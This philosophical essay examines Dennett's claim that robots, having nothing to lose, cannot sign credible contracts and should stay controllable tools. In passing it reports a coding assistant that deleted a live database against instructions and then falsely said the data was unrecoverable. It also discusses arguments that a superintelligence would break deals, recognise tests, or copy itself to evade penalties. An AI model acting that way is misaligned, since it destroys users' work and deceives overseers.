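# Dennett's argument that AI systems have nothing to lose and should remain tools

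## Dennett, functionalism and the complaint that computers do not care

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote about consciousness, free will, evolution and religion. For some fifty years he was one of the most prominent philosophers to defend the possibility of thinking machines. Yet in several texts from 2017 to 2023, he argued that AI systems cannot be morally responsible agents because they have nothing to lose from any penalty. He also argued that people should build intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues.

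The two positions look hard to combine, but Dennett had not changed his mind about machines. In 2013 he told an Oxford audience that he had defended strong AI for his whole career and still did (transcript, *if brains are computers what kind of computers are they*). Strong AI is the thesis that a computer with the right organisation would really have a mind, not merely simulate one. The journalist Thornhill (2017), in *Philosopher Daniel Dennett on AI, robots and religion*, quoted him saying that a machine could in principle have human consciousness, since "that's what we are".

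In June 2019 Dennett told the philosopher Henry Shevlin, in *Interview with Daniel Dennett* (Shevlin 2019), that conscious robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities, were possible but not coming soon. A few minutes later he gave his motto, "Smart tools, not artificial colleagues", and said he had some early thoughts about the political and legal work of preventing AGI. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* he was blunter: "Possible in principle, absolutely no secret ingredients, but we're not going to see it." One reason he gave was that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and the ones we could make would be less wonderful.

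Part of Dennett's case is out of date. He told Shevlin that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was roughly as far from a conscious, autonomous agent as an abacus is from Watson, and he pointed out that you couldn't have a conversation with Watson. AI systems are now best known for holding conversations. But the arguments about responsibility do not depend on machines being bad at talking, so this change does not undermine them.

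If a mind needs no secret ingredient, what do AI systems lack that keeps them from being responsible? Dennett may have found an ordinary, describable feature of brains that computers happen not to have, or he may have accepted, without acknowledging it, something his opponents had insisted on all along. We first need to understand his theory of mind to tell which.

### How Dennett thought a mind could be built

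Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. In a standard illustration given by the philosopher Brian Epstein, who taught alongside Dennett at Tufts, a human, a dog, a computer and a Martian all have the same cognitive process if their machinery performs the same high-level operations. *Daniel Dennett* (Epstein 2025) describes Dennett's own version as finer-grained. In that version, the science includes every detail that makes a difference anywhere in a system's activity, to what it can tell apart, report, remember or control, and leaves out only details that never do.

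A coarse-grained functionalist who sees a brain and a computer give the same answers has little reason to look further. Dennett's functionalism is finer-grained, so he could look inside, find that the two work differently, and conclude that they also differ mentally, provided the inner difference shows up somewhere in what the systems do. He could not object to silicon itself, because on his view a silicon system with all the right functions would have the mental states too.

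Dennett's best-known tool is the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. You ask what it wants and believes, and you expect it to do whatever makes sense given both. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1996. An opponent could not work out its next move from its circuits, so the practical method is to assume that it wants to win and can see which pieces are exposed. In one game, Deep Blue took a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king. Dennett insists in The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that nobody but Deep Blue, not even the engineers who built it, had figured out that it had time to do this.

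Dennett meant "figured out" seriously. Epstein describes him as a mild realist about beliefs, who holds that we are entitled to attribute them when doing so picks out a pattern that no simpler description would capture. People easily overdo this, taking the intentional stance even towards dolls, and Epstein notes that present AI systems are very good at getting us to take it towards them.

An agent in this thin sense need not be one we can blame. In the same essay, Dennett observes that cheating is unthinkable to a machine like Deep Blue, and that an agent with nothing to do but play chess has no way of committing a misdeed. In an early draft, *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), he considers what could change this. A human grandmaster might throw a game to save a life or keep a promise. If someone expanded Deep Blue's horizons, it too could move into "the arenas of injury and benefit" where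 people operate. So in 1996 the shortfall Dennett stressed in Deep Blue was its narrowness, which more engineering might repair. Twenty years later he had in mind a different shortfall, which a much broader machine would share.

Treating something as an agent doesn't explain how it manages to behave like one. A common mistake is to imagine that the eyes send a picture to the brain and that someone in there looks at it. This little man, or homunculus, explains nothing, because he would need a mind of his own, with another little man inside it. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett borrowed his solution from AI programmers, in a passage he quoted thirty years later in a short piece for Edge, an online forum for scientists and philosophers.

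Homuncular functionalism explains a mind by dividing it into parts that each need less intelligence than the whole. Suppose a programmer wants a computer that understands questions in English. She divides the job among subsystems and describes each as though it were a person, such as an evaluator, a rememberer, a discriminator or an overseer. Then she divides each of those into smaller, stupider helpers, and keeps going until the ones at the bottom only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. At that point, the explanation no longer depends on a little man, or homunculus, whose own mind still needs explaining.

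Dennett recalls in Big Think's *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind* that in his first book he disparaged replacing the little man with a committee, because he thought it only made matters worse. He later saw that this was progress if each member did only part of the job.

Dennett applied the same thought to nature as well as to programs, and summed it up in the slogan "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The chick then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but, as Dennett told Shevlin, it has no idea that this is the reason for what it does. Natural selection produced this behaviour without understanding the reason either. In his 2013 talk, Dennett compared Alan Turing to Darwin on this point. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who had to understand arithmetic to do it, and Turing showed that the understanding was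 unnecessary. Dennett thought that comprehension comes late and is built from many layers of uncomprehending competence.

Together, these ideas make a strong case that a machine could think, but they leave out need. The members of the 1978 committee evaluate, remember and oversee without needing anything, and the functionary at the bottom picks the larger number with nothing to gain or lose. Dennett came to think this picture was wrong about brains, because neurons, unlike adders in a chip, have to compete for what keeps them alive. He presented the change as a repair to a theory that was still basically right. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suspect that it was more consequential than he recognised.

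### What the phenomenologists said was missing

Other philosophers had described a similar gap for decades. Phenomenologists such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, held that understanding requires that things matter to the one who understands. Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a persistent critic of early AI research, argued that any situation contains endlessly many facts, and that a person picks out the few relevant to what she is doing because she has needs and concerns, and a body with which to pursue them. A program has none of these, so its programmers must specify in advance what counts as relevant, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he argued that optimists about AI had to show how a machine could ignore this human context, or how someone could program it.

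Haugeland made the point more briefly in his essay "Understanding Natural Language" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1979), where he said that computers don't give a damn. The remark now circulates in a longer form, "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, the computer scientist Terry Winograd quoted that version in 2024, but the wiki is a secondhand source for the exact words.

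In the essay, Haugeland describes a friend whose pet rat took fright at a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. Very sheepishly, she let the jeans down in public and pulled the rat out, to applause. Someone translating this story into German has to choose among several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. To choose correctly, the translator has to see that the incident was embarrassing. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on the essay, explains Haugeland's argument that embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a self that it minds having compromised. Haugeland used the term "existential holism" for the idea that understanding a sentence can draw on the reader's whole sense of having a life that can go well or badly.

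Taken as a prediction about translation, Haugeland's claim has not held up well. Software now translates such stories into German fluently, and nobody thinks it feels embarrassment. A defender of Haugeland can answer that choosing the right word was only ever evidence of understanding, and that machines can produce this evidence in another way. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, instead defends the essay as a claim about what makes understanding possible at all. He reads "giving a damn" as a combination of care and the capacity to take responsibility. Haugeland himself moved in that direction. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis, he expressed the view that responsibility is the defining feature of human intelligence.

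By the time Dennett started writing about responsibility and AI, Haugeland, whom he knew well, had already tied responsibility to caring and denied that computers were capable of either. The two had written *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) for a reference work, explaining how a thought can be about something. But in his 2008 piece for Edge, Dennett credited nobody in particular with the complaint that a computer could never care about anything, calling it a "common folk intuition". He granted that there was something in it, then gave his own explanation in terms of how computers distribute power and processing time.

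### The texts, and a phrase that is not in them

Dennett never set out the whole argument in one place. Readers have to assemble it from a handful of works that differ considerably in length and audience. Tufts University's *Publications*, a list of his papers, gives the details of the shorter ones.

- 2017: *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a book on how minds evolved. Its eighth chapter revises homuncular functionalism.
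- 2017: "Thinking like animals or thinking like colleagues?", with Enoch Lambert, a two-page commentary on a paper about building machines that learn and think as people do.
- 2019: "What Can We Do?", a chapter in *Possible Minds*, a collection of twenty-five views of AI.
- 2019: "Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom", the Amherst Lecture in Philosophy, twenty-two pages long.
- 2021: *Just Deserts*, a debate in book form with Gregg Caruso, a philosopher who denies that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame or punishment.
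- May 2023: "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay in *The Atlantic* on AI systems that pass for human beings.
- 2023: *I've Been Thinking*, his memoir.

Dennett's remarks on caring do not amount to a finished theory. The 2017 book is the natural place to look for an account of caring, but Prospect's reviewer complained that Dennett says almost nothing in it about sensations or affective states. Much of what follows is therefore reconstruction, and some of it is based on only a few sentences.

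Commentators often sum up the argument by saying that AI systems have no skin in the game. The idiom comes from business, where having skin in the game means risking your own money in a venture. It fits Dennett's point well enough, but it seems to be his readers' label rather than his own. For example, *Desire homuncularism*, an abstract that builds on the 2017 book, uses the phrase in its subtitle and applies it to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and more tentatively to language models.

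The label "skin in the game" also has two meanings. It can mean that someone else is able to penalize you if you act badly, or that you care how things turn out. Dennett said that AI systems have nothing to lose and that they care about nothing, and he had separate arguments for these claims.

### Nothing to lose, nothing to care about, and better as tools

Dennett argues that AI systems have nothing to lose, so a robot cannot make a credible promise. A promise is worth little from someone who cannot suffer for breaking it. His premise is a claim about penalties, so its truth depends partly on the machine and partly on what courts, owners and customers can do to the machine.

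The claim that AI systems care about nothing is about how they work inside and does not depend on courts or contracts. Dennett's reason for it, in his piece for Edge, was that a computer's "internal economy has no built-in risks or opportunities". In the same passage, he asked why silicon should be any less suited to caring than organic molecules.

If a system really cares about nothing, it is hard to see how it could lose anything, at least if losing means ending up worse off by its own standards. But a machine could care intensely about finishing a project and still be beyond the reach of most of the penalties we know how to impose, for example because its owner keeps a hundred copies of it in different countries. Evidence that some future AI system cares about its goals would therefore refute Dennett's claim that computers do not care, but not his claim that they have nothing to lose.

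Dennett's recommendation that AI systems stay tools doesn't follow from the claim that present systems have nothing to lose, or from the claim that they care about nothing. Someone could accept both and conclude that engineers should start building systems that do have something to lose and do care. The recommendation even presupposes that the engineers might succeed, since a policy against building something impossible would be unnecessary. Dennett told Shevlin that his reason was control: "Smart tools, we can control. Artificial colleagues, we can't." That is a worry about what capable agents would do, and it would be just as pressing if they had a great deal to lose.

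Responsibility and the difficulty of controlling a machine may be more closely linked than Dennett spelled out in that interview. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that a system indifferent to its own goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one that really cares about them is more likely to fight for them. If so, giving a machine the concern that responsibility seems to require would also make it harder to control.

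## Why a robot could not sign a contract

Dennett (2019) made his main case about penalties in *What Can We Do?*, his chapter for *Possible Minds*, which WIRED excerpted in February 2019. He recalled once challenging his students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract with you, on its own behalf rather than for a human owner. The robot would need to have, and deserve, the legal standing of a morally responsible agent, which small children lack. Being able to understand the clauses or hold a pen would not be enough.

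Lawyers were asking something similar. In a draft from the same month, Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, asked whether contract law could still operate once machines could exchange promises with people, and how it might adapt. Dennett's answer was that robots of the kind we usually imagine would not qualify. Like Superman, they are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. He wrote the argument as a single paragraph, but it has several steps:

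1. To sign a contract on its own behalf, a robot must be able to make a promise that the other party has good reason to believe.
2. A promise is believable only if the promiser would suffer for breaking it.
3. The penalty for a robot would be confinement or dismantling.
4. Confinement is no hardship to a robot unless engineers install a "wanderlust" that it cannot ignore or disable, and a robot clever enough to sign contracts would be good at getting round this.
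5. Dismantling does not kill a robot if its software and memories survive, and digital copying makes them easy to preserve.
6. So a robot would not suffer for breaking its promise, and it cannot sign.

The third step is easy to miss because Dennett put it as a question. He asked what the penalty would be, suggested locking the robot in a cell or scrapping it, and explained why neither would work. The argument works only if no other penalties count.

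Dennett asked readers who doubted that dismantling would be harmless to imagine that we could make backups of people every week. You could dive off a high bridge on Saturday without a bungee cord, and on Sunday morning someone would start up your backup from Friday night. You wouldn't remember the jump, but you could enjoy watching a video of it.

The thought experiment shows how much of human morality depends on death being final. If everyone had backups, killing someone would be more like wiping out a few days of their memory, and risking your life for a stranger would no longer be heroic. But a backed-up person sentenced to ten years in prison would still have to serve ten years. So the thought experiment supports Dennett's claim about dismantling, but his claim about confinement needs separate support.

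The thought experiment also assumes that the person who wakes up on Sunday is you. If you think the jumper died and a replacement watched the video, backups are much less comforting. A robot that thought this way about its own copies would have as much to fear from dismantling as people have from death. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a blog post on Dennett's chapter, observed that he treats future conscious machines as though they were made of data, while people are one-off historical entities, and took this contrast as a reason to doubt that consciousness could be purely digital. Dennett did not share this doubt, so he could not use it to explain why a robot should be indifferent to which copy survives, and whether a robot is indifferent depends on what it wants.

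### An ability and a status

Over several decades, Dennett developed a theory of what makes someone deserve to be held responsible. According to this theory, a being must have a certain ability, and other people must grant it a certain status.

The ability is self-control. Dennett (2018), in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, found a simple form of it in bacteria, oak trees and ants, which can detect opportunities and respond to them. People have far more options to manage, including what to think about next. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the Amherst Lecture, described free will as an especially powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. He thought we could have it whether or not physics fixes everything in advance, because causing something is different from controlling it. Firing a rifle causes the bullet's path, but nobody can steer the bullet after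 it leaves the barrel, whereas a drone's pilot can see where the drone is going and correct its course. In *Just Deserts*, a debate with Caruso, Dennett argued that your past causes what you do but does not control you, since it can't monitor your behaviour and adjust.

A responsible agent's self-control must also respond to reasons. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, described a bridge player who thoughtlessly plays her ace when a low card would have been better. He compared her with a robotic doll that always plays its highest card in the suit. The player could have held back her ace if she had noticed a reason to, but the doll would have played its highest card regardless. Dennett thought this difference was why we try to reason with adults and not with bears or babies.

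This account does not rule out a manufactured agent. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett compared life to a marathon with a staggered start. A head start of a few yards would be unfair in a sprint, but over a marathon other luck matters more. The philosopher Bruce Waller found it absurd to think that luck evens out this way, and he may be right about people who start very far back. But if Dennett's argument works for people, it also works for robots, and a robot could not excuse itself by blaming its programmers any more than a person could by blaming her parents.

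The status needed to sign a contract is harder for a robot to get. In the abstract for a 2018 lecture, CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett*, Dennett compared moral responsibility to ownership and money, which are real even though a culture created them and has to maintain them. He illustrated this with baseball in his review of Waller's book, *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"*. A ball that travels 350 feet may be a home run when one that travels 348 feet is a fly ball. That line isn't found in nature, but Dennett considered the rule fair because the people likely to play have negotiated it. He said the same about the rule in most American states that you can't drive until you are sixteen. The review also quotes his advice from *Freedom Evolves* (2003) to use ethics to settle what we should mean by terms like "could have done otherwise", and not to try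 to ground ethics in metaphysics.

People mostly want the status of moral agent, because the alternative is worse. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* borrows an example from Dennett and Caruso in which a driver who pleads incompetence to get out of a speeding ticket may avoid the fine but will lose their licence. Dennett called the people who hold the status the Moral Agents Club. Why Evolution Is True's *Short take on a book* (2021) objects that nobody chooses whether to be a member, since nobody chooses whether to be responsive to reasons. For robots, though, engineers would choose whether to build that responsiveness, and the rest of us would choose whether to grant the status.

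### What punishment is for

Dennett rejected retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should suffer simply because they have done wrong, but he still thought that people can deserve punishment. In *Just Deserts*, he imagined that you make him a promise and he changes his plans because he trusts you. He then finds that you have broken it without an excuse. In blaming you, he holds you "deserving of negative consequences". He argued that this is fair because we all depend on being able to count on one another, and autonomous people have tacitly accepted that others will hold them to account.

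Contracts were central to Dennett's view well before he wrote about robots signing them. In his review of Waller, he described someone who fails to deliver on a contract and then refuses to pay the penalty it specifies. If lawsuits don't work, the state may eventually take him by force and put him on trial. Dennett argued that nobody has coerced this person, who joined a system backed by force when he signed. He considered the system a wonderful bargain, because contracts are only carefully written promises and promising is "the very glue of civilization". In a Tufts Now interview, *Do We Deserve Our Punishments and Our Rewards* (2021), he said, "The law that has no punishment is just a suggestion."

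Dennett justified punishment by the good it does. Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, a review of the debate, stresses that people who break the rules are jailed chiefly to deter others. If this is the point of punishment, a robot that no penalty can deter seems to have no place in the system.

### The arithmetic of a promise

A simple model of deterrence makes the argument more precise. A person who cares only about gains and losses keeps a promise if *G* is smaller than *p* × *L*, where *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is the loss if caught.

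In an example with invented figures, a roofer takes a $10,000 deposit and could disappear with it. If she does, she has a 50% chance of getting caught, which would cost her $50,000 in fines, legal costs and future work. A roofing robot with a weekly backup faces the same temptation. If a court has it dismantled, it starts up again on new hardware, having lost a few days of memories and a little working time, which it values at $1,000.

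| Who makes the promise | Gain from breaking it | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $10,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Backed-up robot | $10,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $500 | No |
| Backed-up robot, always caught | $10,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Robot with 600 copies that share a reputation | $10,000 | 50% | $60,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

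The strong part of Dennett's argument is that better policing would not help with the backed-up robot. We can often handle an unreliable person by watching more closely, but the robot loses almost nothing when it is caught. If that loss is smaller than what it gains by breaking a promise, even certain detection won't make it keep the promise.

But Dennett's argument leaves out the business that a robot's copies could lose, which is shown in the last row of the table. Suppose the robot has 600 copies at work, and each would lose $100 of business if customers heard that one of them had run off with a deposit. Copying then makes the robot easier to deter, if customers can tell which robots are copies of which and the robot values the copies' business. Neither condition is certain, but Dennett didn't argue that they would fail, because he considered only confinement and dismantling.

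His own favourite analogy suggests another penalty. Dennett often defended punishment by pointing to the red card in soccer. A red card doesn't imprison or kill anyone. It removes a player from a game that he wants to play, and this works on anyone who wants to play, however tough he is. The equivalent for a robot would be to lose the right to make contracts. (Giving robots money that a court could seize is another option, which raises legal questions of its own.)

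A robot that signs a contract on its own behalf must want something from the other party, or it would have no reason to sign. If a customer hires the robot to build a roof and pays only when it is finished, she can withhold payment until then. So Dennett is wrong to suggest that such a robot would have nothing to lose, since it could lose at least what it signed the contract to get.

This reply works best for ordinary robots doing ordinary business. It fails if the robot gets paid first, or if one betrayal would gain it so much that it would never need to deal with anyone again. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no practical reason to honour a deal it made when it was weaker. In the model, *G* would be enormous and future business with humans would be worth almost nothing. Dennett's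 comparison with Superman fits a superintelligence much better than a roofing robot.

### Would a reliable character be enough?

Superman is an odd example for Dennett to choose. Hardly anything can hurt him, yet people in the comics trust his word because they know what he is like. If that makes sense, a credible promise requires only that the promiser will keep it and that the other party has good reason to think so, even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

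Ordinary life supports this. If a friend promises to water your plants while you are away, you expect her to do it, even though the worst you could do to her if she didn't is complain. We can model this by adding a cost, *C*, that the promiser bears for breaking a promise whether or not she gets caught. She then keeps the promise if *G* is less than *p* × *L* + *C*. If the robot in the second row of the table had a *C* of $10,000, it would keep its promise even though the expected penalty is only $500. *Just an Artifact* cites Dennett's own view that an ethical system should regulate itself as far as possible, because outside control uses too many resources.

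Dennett knew that fear isn't the only reason people keep promises. In *Freedom Evolves*, he drew on the economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions such as guilt keep people honest when they could gain by cheating, and that others can often tell, which makes honest people more attractive partners. But Dennett also thought that good character needs penalties in the background. Waller had pointed to workplaces such as air traffic control, where no-blame policies encourage people to report their mistakes. Dennett replied that these policies work only because controllers could still lose their jobs, their reputations and maybe their freedom if they did something bad enough, a threat so effective that people stop noticing it.

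This seems plausible for people. Children learn to keep their word partly by losing privileges when they don't, and adults who know they can get away with anything often behave worse. It is less clear why it should be true of a machine. If engineers trained a robot to keep its promises and then removed every threat, its behaviour might not change. Dennett came close to granting this. In his rejoinder in Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), he wrote that reward and punishment are as necessary for civilisation as food and water are for life, barring technological "miracles" that turn us all into saints. He was thinking of human nature, which no one knows how to change that much, but engineers have to decide on a robot's character anyway.

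*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that training an AI on examples of keeping deals would probably give it some strange preference that only resembles keeping deals, much as our taste for ice cream bears little relation to the reproductive success that evolution selected for. Such a robot might behave well throughout training and then do something bizarre in a new situation. Conscious Entities calls it bleak to trust only those we can punish, and expresses the hope that conscious machines will prove for themselves that virtue is its own reward. But a customer who has paid a deposit can't check whether a robot has done so.

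The ease of copying a robot makes dismantling it a weak punishment, but it could also help us judge the robot's character before we hire it. We could put copies through a thousand temptations and see how many run off with the money, which we can't do with a human roofer. The test would be imperfect, since a clever robot might recognise that it was a test and an update after the signing might change its character, but the results would still be evidence.

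Dennett's second premise is therefore too strong. A promise can be credible without a penalty. But contracts are especially useful between strangers, who can't tell whether the other party is honest and so rely heavily on the threat of a penalty. Until people can reliably check a robot's character, they have a good practical reason to ask what it would lose by breaking a contract.

### Does invulnerability cancel responsibility?

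Even if nothing would deter a robot, it could still be responsible for breaking its promise. It might understand the promise, see that you are relying on it, have no excuse, and break it anyway. Dennett's complaint, "But you promised me!", seems to fit this robot well.

In 1996, Dennett seems to have agreed. In his essay on HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew, he examines what a machine would need to be guilty of murder. In the version The MIT Press Reader reprinted, he points out that the law doesn't require a murderer to feel guilt or any other emotion. Spock from *Star Trek* could commit murder, because he has purposes and beliefs. Dennett adds that a responsible agent must be able to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, and must know enough about human life to understand what it is doing. He then considers whether insanity,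 brainwashing or duress might excuse HAL, but he never suggests that HAL is too invulnerable to be responsible.

In his 1996 essay, Dennett mentioned that the computer industry could clone HALs by the thousands, as easily as compact discs. He also argued that the astronaut Dave commits assault, not murder, when he disconnects HAL, because he only puts HAL into a reversible coma. In 2019, Dennett used the same fact, that shutting down a computer doesn't destroy it, to argue that robots can't make credible promises. In 1996, however, he thought HAL's fear of disconnection might partly excuse its killings, which makes sense only if HAL had something it was afraid to lose.

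The two texts are easier to reconcile if we separate the rules from the decision about who comes under them. In his foreword to *Just Deserts*, the philosopher Derk Pereboom explains how punishment could work on Dennett's view. Judges might consider only what the offender did, not whether punishing him will deter anyone, while society would keep the practice because it makes people safer. On this view, a dying man who breaks a promise can deserve blame even though he will never face a penalty, because he belongs to a group, human adults, whom penalties usually influence.

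Penalties might hardly ever influence robots as a group. Society would then have little to gain by granting them the status of responsible agents, and since society grants that status, it would have a reason to withhold it. I think this is the best version of the contract argument. It leaves open whether an invulnerable robot could be responsible, but shows that treating it as responsible might do no good. For Dennett, this kind of consideration decides which agents count as responsible.

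Blame might do some good even without a penalty. Caruso told Tufts Now that parents could teach children as art teachers teach students, by asking why they made particular choices and expressing disappointment. Dennett answered that such conversations would not work at all unless they were backed by punishment. He may be right about children, but the robot that wants to sign a contract is assumed to be able to respond to reasons, so explaining what it did wrong might be enough to change its behaviour.

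Besides the objection that robots are invulnerable, Dennett's theory contains a different one, that a robot may be too vulnerable to its owner to make reliable promises. In the Amherst Lecture, he discusses Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving your strings involves protecting them from anyone who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private. In *Just Deserts*, he says that autonomous people have a duty to guard their judgement against manipulation. Most AI systems could not do this, because the companies that own them can inspect, retrain and replace them. If an owner can change a robot's goals overnight, the robot's promise today isn't worth much, however heavy the penalty for breaking it.

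### Reasons that could not move the AI of 2019

Dennett's chapter gives a separate reason to deny that AI systems are responsible. He wrote that the systems of 2019 were not agents at all, because they could not be "moved by reasons" that someone presented to them. They extracted patterns from what people had produced, and they could not reflect on their own thinking or goals.

Penalties can't deter a system that doesn't respond to reasons, because a threat works by giving a reason to act. The contract argument is about a robot that does respond to reasons. Dennett supposes that it has enough cunning and self-knowledge to disable its own wanderlust, which nobody would say of a doll that always plays its highest card.

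In the HAL essay, Dennett explained that to be moved by reasons is to be open to rational persuasion, new evidence and further considerations. By this standard, the claim that AI systems are not moved by reasons looks much weaker than it did in 2019. If you show a current language model a flaw in its plan, it will usually revise the plan, and it can often identify what evidence would make it do so again. Dennett's intentional stance leaves him badly placed to object that the model only appears to be moved by reasons.

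He could more plausibly point out that language models are often moved by bad reasons too. A model may give up a correct answer because the user sounds annoyed. In *Just Deserts*, he also says that reasonable people can adjust their goals as well as their behaviour in response to reasons. It is hard to tell whether a conversation ever changes a model's goals. These objections apply to particular systems, though, and better systems might overcome them.

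Dennett's ground about penalties is therefore more likely to survive improvements in AI than his ground about reasons. As systems get better at following arguments, it becomes harder to say that reasons can't move them. The same improvement doesn't make them vulnerable to penalties, and it may make them less vulnerable, since a more capable robot would be better at hiding a backup or removing a wanderlust that engineers had installed.

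### A provision that someone might waive

Dennett qualified the claim about vulnerability, writing that artificial agents would not share our vulnerability or our mortality "without special provision, which might be waived". He thereby conceded that designers choose whether a robot is invulnerable. A robot could die if its designers stored its memories in only one place, in hardware that destroys them if anyone tries to copy them. If it also wanted to go on living, or to finish some project of its own, it would have something to lose, and Dennett's argument would give no reason to bar it from signing a contract.

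Dennett's argument therefore depends on the word "waived", not on a claim that robots are by nature incapable of signing contracts. People can't opt out of being mortal, so you can rely on a human stranger having something to lose without knowing anything about her. A robot would stay mortal only as long as everyone who could remove its mortality chose not to. Its manufacturer might secretly keep a copy, its owner might pay for an exemption, or the robot might find a way to copy itself. Any one of these would end its mortality, and the other party to the contract might never find out.

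The comparison with Superman suggests too strong a conclusion. A penalty could make a robot's promise credible if the other party could verify that the penalty would still hurt the robot. This would be very difficult with present technology, and Dennett was right that a robot's cleverness would make it harder. People pose a milder form of the same problem, since a debtor can hide money abroad and a defendant can flee the country. Contracts between people still work because most people can't escape the penalties in these ways.

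## Ways of holding an AI system to account

Companies sign contracts every day, although they can't be jailed and feel nothing when they lose a lawsuit. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, quote an old complaint that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Courts dealt with this by taking corporations' money. In 1909 the US Supreme Court even upheld the New York Central railroad's criminal conviction for its employees' actions. Confinement and dismantling, the two penalties Dennett considered for a robot, would look just as useless for a bank.

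The obvious reply is that a company is made up of people who care about a fine even if the company does not, because it reduces shareholders' dividends and may get a manager fired. The comparison with companies therefore shows that something without feelings can be a party to a contract, but not that penalties would deter something with no people in it.

But a customer also wants a contract to compensate her for a breach, as well as deter one. Courts usually try to put the victim of a breach where she would have been if the other side had performed, and they don't much care whether the other side suffers. Suppose the roofing robot has to leave $15,000 with a bank before it takes a $10,000 deposit. If it disappears, the bank pays the customer. She is protected even if the robot is indifferent to the money and she doesn't believe its promise.

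With this protection, a robot that would not suffer for breaking a contract could still sign one worth having, so one step in Dennett's argument fails. But the protection does not produce the robot Dennett asked his students for, one that deserves the standing of a morally responsible agent. Nobody thinks a vending machine has made a promise, even though it protects you in the same way when it jams and returns your coins.

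### What a responsible agent has to be able to do

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit faced a version of this problem in *Group Agency* (2011), where they asked when a group, and not just its members, is responsible for what it does. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes their three conditions and tries them on AI systems:

- **Normative significance.** The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
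- **Judgmental capacity.** It has the understanding, and access to the evidence, that it needs to judge the options.
- **Relevant control.** It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A drug company deciding whether to recall a pill can meet all three conditions, none of which involves pain or penalties. Its safety staff report deaths, its board can see what the deaths mean, and its managers can take the pill off the shelves.

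Suppose an AI agent that runs customer service for an online shop discovers that a heater the shop has been selling catches fire. Its choice between warning the buyers and keeping quiet matters morally, and a current language model could explain why keeping quiet would be wrong. It is harder to say whether the agent has relevant control. That depends partly on practical matters, such as whether it can email the buyers, and partly on whether its judgement about what is right influences what it does.

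Dai thinks the case for treating AI systems as ethical agents fails because a system might represent complicated moral judgements without being able to act on them. Much of the research she criticised in 2024 tested models on hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent an explosion. A good answer to such a dilemma is little evidence that a system can control its actions. Dai concluded that people should stop assessing AI as an ethical agent and treat it as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build.

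AI agents that spend money and run code have more power to act than the models in those tests, but power isn't the same as control. Arbel and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after someone had explicitly told it to change nothing. It then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. The assistant clearly had the power to do damage, but it is much less clear that any judgement of its own guided what it did.

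### Free will without anything to lose

List has since written about AI directly, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), and offers a way to test for control. He starts from Dennett's idea that free will is an ordinary ability of complex agents and needs no exemption from the laws of physics. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent that acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does.

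Causal control means that an agent's high-level states, such as its intentions, make the difference to its actions. List raises his hand in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and he still would have with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. We could apply the same test to the agent that sells heaters. Its goal of keeping buyers safe is in control if it warns them whenever it has that goal, however the request is worded, and stops when it loses the goal. The goal is not in control if an irrelevant phrase in the prompt is enough to change what the agent does.

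List holds that a free agent must be able to do otherwise, which Dennett had sometimes denied. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms, and whom we still regard as having acted freely. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. List therefore has to explain how a deterministic program could be able to do otherwise.

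List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which you describe it. If you specify the state of every logic gate in a computer, only one thing can happen next. If you specify only what the system believes and wants, many different arrangements of the gates fit your description, and they may lead to different actions. He argues that the second kind of possibility is the relevant one for free will, because agents make choices and logic gates don't.

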